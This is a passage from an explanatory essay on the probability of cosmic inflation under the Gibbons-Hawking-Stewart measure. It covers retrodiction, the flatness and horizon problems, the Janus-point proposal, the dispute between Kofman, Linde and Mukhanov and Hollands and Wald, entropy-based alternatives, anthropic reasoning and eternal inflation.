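If we consider only universes that resemble ours today, their total measure is finite, and we can calculate what fraction of them inflated. Carroll and Tam made their estimate this way. Schiffrin and Wald call this method retrodiction and argue that it must give a wrong answer in any universe where entropy increases.

They use the example of a cup of water that has a small ice cube floating in it at 12:00 and has been undisturbed since 11:59. To retrodict its state at 11:59, one takes every microscopic arrangement of molecules compatible with the cup's contents at noon and follows each one backwards. Following them forwards correctly predicts that there will be less ice at 12:01. Because the laws of motion work equally well in both directions, the backwards calculation gives the same answer for 11:59. In almost all of these histories, the cube was smaller then or there was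 only water. In fact the cube was larger and has been melting.

The method fails for the past because entropy was lower then, and low-entropy states have very few microscopic arrangements. The cup's actual history is therefore always among the rarest of those compatible with its present state. Carroll and Tam put the entropy of the observable universe at about 10⁸⁸ in its early, smooth state and 10¹⁰⁴ today. The number of arrangements grows exponentially with entropy, so of all the states from which the present universe could have developed, only about one in exp(10¹⁰⁴) was smooth. In a typical history, the universe began extremely lumpy, with regions where the big bang happened late, and has only now become smooth.

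Retrodiction would also count against parts of cosmology that hardly anyone doubts. A simple, hot, uniform beginning predicts the amounts of light elements we observe, which is why physicists believe these elements formed in the universe's first minutes. As Schiffrin and Wald point out, nobody reached this conclusion by counting the histories that end with today's mixture of elements. Schiffrin and Wald think the case for inflation must also rest on a simple hypothesis about the past whose predictions agree with observation.

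Carroll and Tam accept most of this. They also use the ice cube example, but in reverse. If every molecule in the glass of meltwater reversed direction, an ice cube would form, but nothing visible in the water would reveal this beforehand. A lumpy universe that is about to become smooth would need similar hidden correlations between enormous numbers of particles. They consider a smooth beginning much more plausible because it is simple to describe, and they do not believe that our history was chosen at random according to the measure. Unlike Schiffrin and Wald, they still find the count useful because it shows how much a theory of initial conditions has to explain.

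The ice cube example is also an argument against counting uniform universes at a late time, since this too gives equal weight to late states and infers the past from them. Counting early avoids that mistake, but if probability is spread evenly over all early states, including lumpy ones, nearly every universe starts out lumpy. Carroll and Tam note that most such universes stay lumpy. An early count therefore gives a high probability of inflation only if one assumes that the universe began nearly uniform.

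### A finite measure on shapes

In *Entropy and the Typicality of Universes*, Barbour, Koslowski and Mercati (2015) try to avoid both the infinite total and the need for a special beginning. They argue that the overall size of the universe has no physical meaning, because there is nothing outside the universe to measure it against. Only ratios of distances matter, and these define its shape.

Their simplest example is a set of particles moving freely through empty space. The square of the system's overall size is a quadratic function of time, so it has a single minimum. Long before or after that moment, every particle is moving almost directly towards or away from the centre, and positions and velocities are closely correlated. Picking positions and velocities independently therefore gives a state near the minimum.

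Barbour and colleagues call this moment the Janus point, after the Roman god who looks in two directions. Subject to some natural restrictions, they find one in every solution of a model in which particles attract one another by Newtonian gravity. At the Janus point the particles are spread out fairly uniformly, and in both directions of time they gather into clusters. Observers on either side would regard the Janus point as their past, and within the clusters they would see entropy increase away from it. On this account the increase of entropy follows from the laws of motion and needs no special initial condition. Counting histories at the Janus point also avoids the ice-cube mistake, because the reasoning then runs from the observers' past towards their present.

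Once the overall size is removed, each solution corresponds to one point in the space of possible Janus-point data, and that space has a finite measure. Barbour and colleagues can therefore spread probability evenly over it without a cutoff.

This doesn't settle the probability of inflation, because inflation cannot occur in the model, which contains Newtonian particles but no scalar field or curved space. Barbour and colleagues expect the approach to apply to the real universe if the big bang was a Janus point, with another universe on its far side in which time runs the other way. They also justify the even spread by the principle of indifference, which they call the only rational choice, so McCoy's objection applies to them as well.

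The choice of moment matters here too, because shapes converge as the system moves away from the Janus point. An even spread over shapes at a later time would give different probabilities. Barbour and colleagues prefer the Janus point because the data there are free of the correlations that develop later. But this is still an argument for counting at a particular moment, much like the case for counting at the bounce in loop quantum cosmology.

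## What follows for fine-tuning and anthropic arguments

The complaint that a flat, smooth beginning is improbable is a claim about how common such beginnings are, so one can also apply the GHS measure to it. The measure gives very different results for flatness and smoothness.

### Whether flatness needs an explanation

On the slice H = H*, a curved universe has the scale factor a = 1/(H*√|Ω_k|). Putting this into the factor a² da gives, up to a constant,

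|Ω_k|^(−5/2) dΩ_k.

The weight grows without limit as Ω_k approaches zero. For the quadratic potential, universes with |Ω_k| above a small value ε have a finite total measure, proportional to ε^(−3/2), while flatter universes have an infinite total measure.

Carroll and Tam conclude that almost all homogeneous universes are flat and that the flatness problem "does not exist". People who state the problem usually assume, without saying so, that all values of Ω_k at the Planck time are equally likely. David Coule estimates in *Canonical measure and the flatness of a FRW universe* that a universe without inflation must have had |Ω_k| below about 10⁻⁶⁰ at that time to be nearly flat now. If all values were equally likely, the chance of that would also be about 10⁻⁶⁰. Carroll and Tam reply that this assumption ignores the measure that general relativity supplies, which puts nearly all the weight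 near Ω_k = 0. The same peak appears for any potential and in universes that contain only matter or radiation, so hidden inflation is not responsible. Carroll (2014), in *In What Sense Is the Early Universe Fine-Tuned?*, still calls the flatness problem "simply a misunderstanding".

Gibbons and Turok agree that the measure favours flat universes, but they warn that this result depends mainly on the cutoff. If one merges all universes with |Ω_k| below a cutoff ΔΩ_k, about 97% of the remaining measure lies within a factor of ten of that cutoff, so the choice of cutoff determines the typical curvature.

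Coule had raised two other difficulties in 1994. If we count universes when they are about the Planck length in size, those that would still be flat today have densities of at least 10⁶⁰ times the Planck density, at which nobody trusts the classical equations. Don Page pointed out to Coule that counting at a fixed density avoids this, since the weight then comes from very large universes. Coule answered that ȧ would be enormous in such universes. But ȧ is large there only because a is, and the Hubble parameter H, which governs local physics, can stay below the Planck scale. Coule's objection therefore matters mainly to those who think the universe began at about the Planck size.

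The second difficulty arises for potentials that level off at large φ, as in the R² model of inflation, which fits observations far better than the quadratic potential. If the total energy exceeds the height of the plateau, φ can take any value on the slice, so the integral over φ is infinite too. Universes of any given curvature then have infinite measure, and flat ones no longer have a clear advantage.

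McCoy (2017), in *Can Typicality Arguments Dissolve Cosmology's Flatness Problem?*, argues that Carroll and Tam misjudge which universes are typical, even for the quadratic potential. Flat, positively curved and negatively curved universes occupy three separate phase spaces, each with infinite measure. Replacing the scale factor a with the curvature maps the whole flat class to the single point Ω_k = 0, so curved universes do not in fact have measure zero. Almost all curved universes are still flatter than any chosen threshold, but McCoy sees no principled way to choose a threshold for "nearly flat". Whatever the curvature of our universe, almost all others with the same H are flatter, so one could just as well ask why ours is so curved.

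McCoy is right about the curved universes, and the missing threshold is a good reason not to read the measure as a probability distribution for curvature. But it does less to revive the flatness problem, which depends on the claim that a universe as flat as ours is improbable. For the quadratic potential, the measure does not support that claim at any threshold.

### Why inflation cannot make smooth universes common

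For a single ripple, Carroll and Tam found that the measure gives equal weight to equal ranges of amplitude and momentum. It isn't concentrated near zero, so a typical universe is very lumpy and the horizon problem remains. Carroll thinks the usual wording of that problem misses the point. If distant regions were never in contact, nothing made their temperatures agree, but that alone is no reason to expect them to differ. Under the measure, there is a reason to expect differences, because smooth early states are a very small share of the possibilities.

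Inflation would solve the problem if it turned a wide range of initial states into smooth universes. Roger Penrose outlined an argument against any such mechanism in 1979, before anyone had proposed inflation as a solution. One can calculate the total measure of all the states that resemble our universe today from present conditions alone. By Liouville's theorem, the early states that lead to them have the same total measure. A scalar field with an inflationary potential changes which early states these are, but it cannot increase their total measure.

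Suppose 1,000 people walk through a building to 1,000 seats, each to a different seat. If the front row has ten seats, ten people will reach it however the corridors are rebuilt, though rebuilding them can change which ten.

The argument assumes that the laws of physics are reversible and that one can treat our region as a closed system with a fixed number of states. If both assumptions hold, inflation does not make universes like ours more common. Carroll and Tam estimate that it accounts for at most a tiny fraction of them.

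Carroll and Tam nevertheless think that inflation would help a future theory of initial conditions. With inflation, a patch about one Planck length across could grow into everything we see, and it could start with any ripples below the Planck scale. Without inflation, the starting region has to be far larger and extremely uniform. A physical process might more easily produce the small patch, even though that patch has less measure.

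### The defence of inflation

Kofman, Linde and Mukhanov (2002) put more weight on the small patch in *Inflationary Theory and Alternative Cosmology*. They were answering Stefan Hollands and Robert Wald, who had argued that inflation should be rare in universes that expand from a big bang and later collapse. Hollands and Wald reasoned that if the measure treats both directions of time alike, inflation after the bang must be as common as its reverse, deflation, before the crunch, and a collapsing universe full of ordinary matter hardly ever deflates.

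Kofman and colleagues start instead with a closed universe of about the Planck size and density. Its energy is divided among the field's motion, spatial variation and potential. They see no reason why the probability that the potential energy dominates should be exponentially small, and suggest it is perhaps 1/2, 1/10 or 1/100. If the potential energy does not dominate, the universe collapses within about 10⁻⁴³ seconds and never contains observers. Without inflation, by contrast, the region we now observe would have consisted of more than 10⁸⁸ Planck-sized domains when it was at the Planck density.

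They also deny that inflation preserves the measure. An inflating patch can start with a mass of 10⁻⁵ grams and no particles, and end with more than 10^(10¹²) particles. Reversing the expansion would not squeeze all of these particles back into the original patch, so they think one cannot infer the odds of inflation from a collapsing universe.

Hollands and Wald, in *Comment on Inflation and Alternative Cosmology*, reply that creating particles does not create degrees of freedom, because these belong to the field and exist whether or not it is in its lowest-energy state. Particle creation is irreversible in the same way as breaking an egg, and this kind of irreversibility is compatible with Liouville's theorem. A long series of irreversible processes is evidence that the universe began in a very special state. They concede that expansion may bring new modes into the range where known physics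 applies, which is close to the point of disagreement.

Gibbons and Turok criticise the starting assumptions. They object that no process had time to spread the energy evenly among its three forms, and that the argument about rapid collapse applies only to closed universes. Negatively curved and nearly flat universes, which make up most of their count, can survive even if the field starts out moving fast.

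Hollands and Wald doubt that anyone can estimate the odds without knowing what set the initial conditions. They compare the task to guessing whether cows on a distant planet would be green. A physicist might base the estimate on green's share of the visible spectrum, a chemist on the share of common compounds that are green, and a biologist on the value of camouflage. Kofman and colleagues' picture of a tiny universe at the Planck density is a similar guess. If it is correct, inflation may well be likely, but the GHS measure neither supports it nor rules it out.

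### Simulations of lumpy beginnings

Whether a lumpy region can inflate is a question about dynamics, which computer simulations can test. *Cosmology using numerical relativity*, a 2024 review, covers simulations that solve Einstein's full equations for such regions. William East, Matthew Kleban, Andrei Linde and Leonardo Senatore simulated expanding universes in which the energy of the field's spatial variations initially exceeded its potential energy. Some dense regions collapsed into black holes, but the rest kept expanding and eventually inflated, provided the field started on a flat enough part of its potential everywhere. Katy Clough and colleagues found that inflation is similarly robust in models where the field travels a long way, but much weaker variations can prevent it in models where the field travels only a short way.

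According to Joana's *Beginning inflation in conformally curved spacetimes* (2024), David Garfinkle, Anna Ijjas and Paul Steinhardt object that inflation smooths the universe only if space is conformally flat at the start, meaning that it is ordinary flat space stretched by different amounts at different points. Joana tested this claim by running simulations without that special condition.

These simulations show which initial conditions lead to inflation, but not how much weight each should have. They also do not affect Carroll and Tam's estimate, which depends only on whether a universe was smooth when inflation would have ended. A universe that starts out lumpy and inflates successfully meets that condition, just as one that starts out smooth does.

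### Flatness and smoothness from entropy

Turok later proposed an explanation that does without inflation. Turok and Boyle (2022), in *Gravitational entropy and the flatness, homogeneity and isotropy puzzles*, use a method that Hawking developed for black holes. They treat time as an imaginary number, find solutions that repeat periodically in it, and read an entropy from each solution. For a nearly flat universe containing radiation and dark energy, the gravitational entropy is

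S_g ≈ 2.18 S_r S_Λ^(1/4),

where S_r is the total entropy of the radiation and S_Λ is the entropy of an otherwise empty universe with the same dark energy.

At a given density, S_r is proportional to the volume of space, and a flatter universe has a larger volume. The number of states is the exponential of the entropy, so it rises far more steeply with volume than the GHS measure does. If S_g is a thousand times S_Λ, curvature contributes at most a hundredth as much to the expansion rate as radiation and dark energy together. Small density ripples and gravitational waves lower the entropy, so the most probable universe is smooth as well as flat. In *Thermodynamic solution of the homogeneity, isotropy and flatness puzzles* (2022), Boyle and Turok extended the idea to the cosmological constant and argued that entropy favours a small positive value.

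The result depends on a condition at the big bang that makes the universe before it a mirror image of the universe after it. The 2022 calculation with radiation also leaves out massive fields and black holes, which Turok and Boyle say it must eventually include. Leaving out black holes is a serious gap because they hold most of the entropy in today's universe. Penrose estimates that the matter we can observe would have an entropy of about 10¹²² if it formed a single black hole, compared with about 10⁸⁸ for the early universe. The finding that small ripples lower the entropy therefore doesn't establish that a smooth universe has more entropy than one full of black holes.

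### What observers can add

Anthropic arguments use the fact that we can only find ourselves in a universe that allows observers. One can make them by assigning a prior probability to each possible universe and then updating it on the existence of observers, or by counting observers in different regions of a single enormous universe. Gibbons and Turok distinguish these two approaches, and their measure concerns only the first.

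Bayes' rule gives the update. If O is the fact that observers exist, then

odds of inflation given O = prior odds × P(O | inflation) / P(O | no inflation).

With the late count, the prior probability of inflation is exp(−180), or about 7 × 10⁻⁷⁹. Inflation then becomes more likely than not only if observers are more than about 10⁷⁸ times as likely to exist in an inflating universe as in one that doesn't inflate. Since no probability exceeds 1, fewer than about one in 10⁷⁸ of the non-inflating universes could contain observers. With the early count, the prior is 0.99996, so the odds favour inflation by about 25,000 to 1 even before observers are considered.

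Weighting each universe by its number of observers doesn't change the odds of inflation in a late count if observers are simply proportional to volume at that time, because inflating and non-inflating universes have the same range of sizes when the count is made. This is true even though 60 e-folds multiply the volume of space by e¹⁸⁰, exactly the size of the late count's penalty on inflation.

Conditioning on more of what we see does not solve the problem either. Suppose that every inflating universe looks like ours, and that only one in a billion of the others does. The odds of inflation then improve by a factor of a billion, but only to about 7 × 10⁻⁷⁰. After conditioning, the probability of inflation depends on the relative sizes of two groups of histories that end like ours, those with inflation and those without it. If the second group is far larger, inflation stays improbable, because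 both groups fit the observations. Carroll and Tam's tiny fraction is already a comparison of this kind.

The solution is to reject equal weights, as the objections to retrodiction suggest. Gibbons and Turok likewise regard their measure as a baseline for judging theories. By their definition of information, a theory that guaranteed 60 e-folds would have to add 180 units, or about 260 bits, to that baseline.

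Anthropic arguments do not require a late measure, despite what Gibbons and Turok suggest. One can assign probabilities at the beginning and still discard the universes that turn out to have no observers, just as one can study lottery winners without changing the odds of the draw. Coule makes a similar point about recalculating the measure at a later time, when "the die has been cast" because the early universe has already set a history's course.

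Coule also describes a case in which selection by observers would work. For a potential such as V = tanh²φ, closed universes almost certainly collapse, and open ones almost certainly inflate. The universes that fail to inflate contain no observers, so the ratio in Bayes' rule has no upper limit, and any observer could infer that inflation had occurred even if collapse were vastly more common.

In general, nobody knows that ratio. Schiffrin and Wald decline to use anthropic arguments because we understand so little about what conscious observers require. They add that many such arguments assume observers need the conditions we observe, so it is no surprise that these arguments predict a universe like ours. Life also seems to need much less than we see, since one galaxy might be enough and the universe is smooth across billions of light years.

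### Eternal inflation

Some cosmologists think the rarity of inflation does not matter as long as it starts once. In many models, quantum fluctuations keep pushing the field back up its potential in some places. Those places keep inflating and add volume faster than it is lost where inflation ends, so the process produces an unlimited number of separate regions, often called pocket universes. Kofman and colleagues say this makes the question of initial conditions "nearly irrelevant".

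Coule objects that the first patch still has to form, which could be extremely unlikely. Carroll and Tam argue that, of all the histories that could have led to the whole multiverse at a late time, only a tiny fraction began with a single smooth patch. This fraction shrinks as the multiverse grows, because more degrees of freedom must have started in their lowest-energy states within a Planck-sized region. To remove the fine-tuning, one would have to show that eternal inflation starts from ordinary, disordered states.

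This answer relies on retrodiction, so it is not good evidence that eternal inflation never began. But it shows that producing many universes later does not make the initial patch less special. If some unknown process can make such a patch, Kofman and colleagues may be right that most observers live in its descendants, but that claim requires a way to count observers.

An eternally inflating universe contains infinitely many regions of each kind, so the share of observers in any one kind depends on the order of counting, just as the share of integers that are even does. Gibbons and Turok doubt that such counts can be made precise. One could instead consider only what a single observer's path through spacetime can reach. Carroll and Tam warn that this leads to another difficulty if the present accelerating expansion lasts long enough, because random fluctuations would eventually produce isolated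 brains with false memories, and these could outnumber observers who evolved normally.
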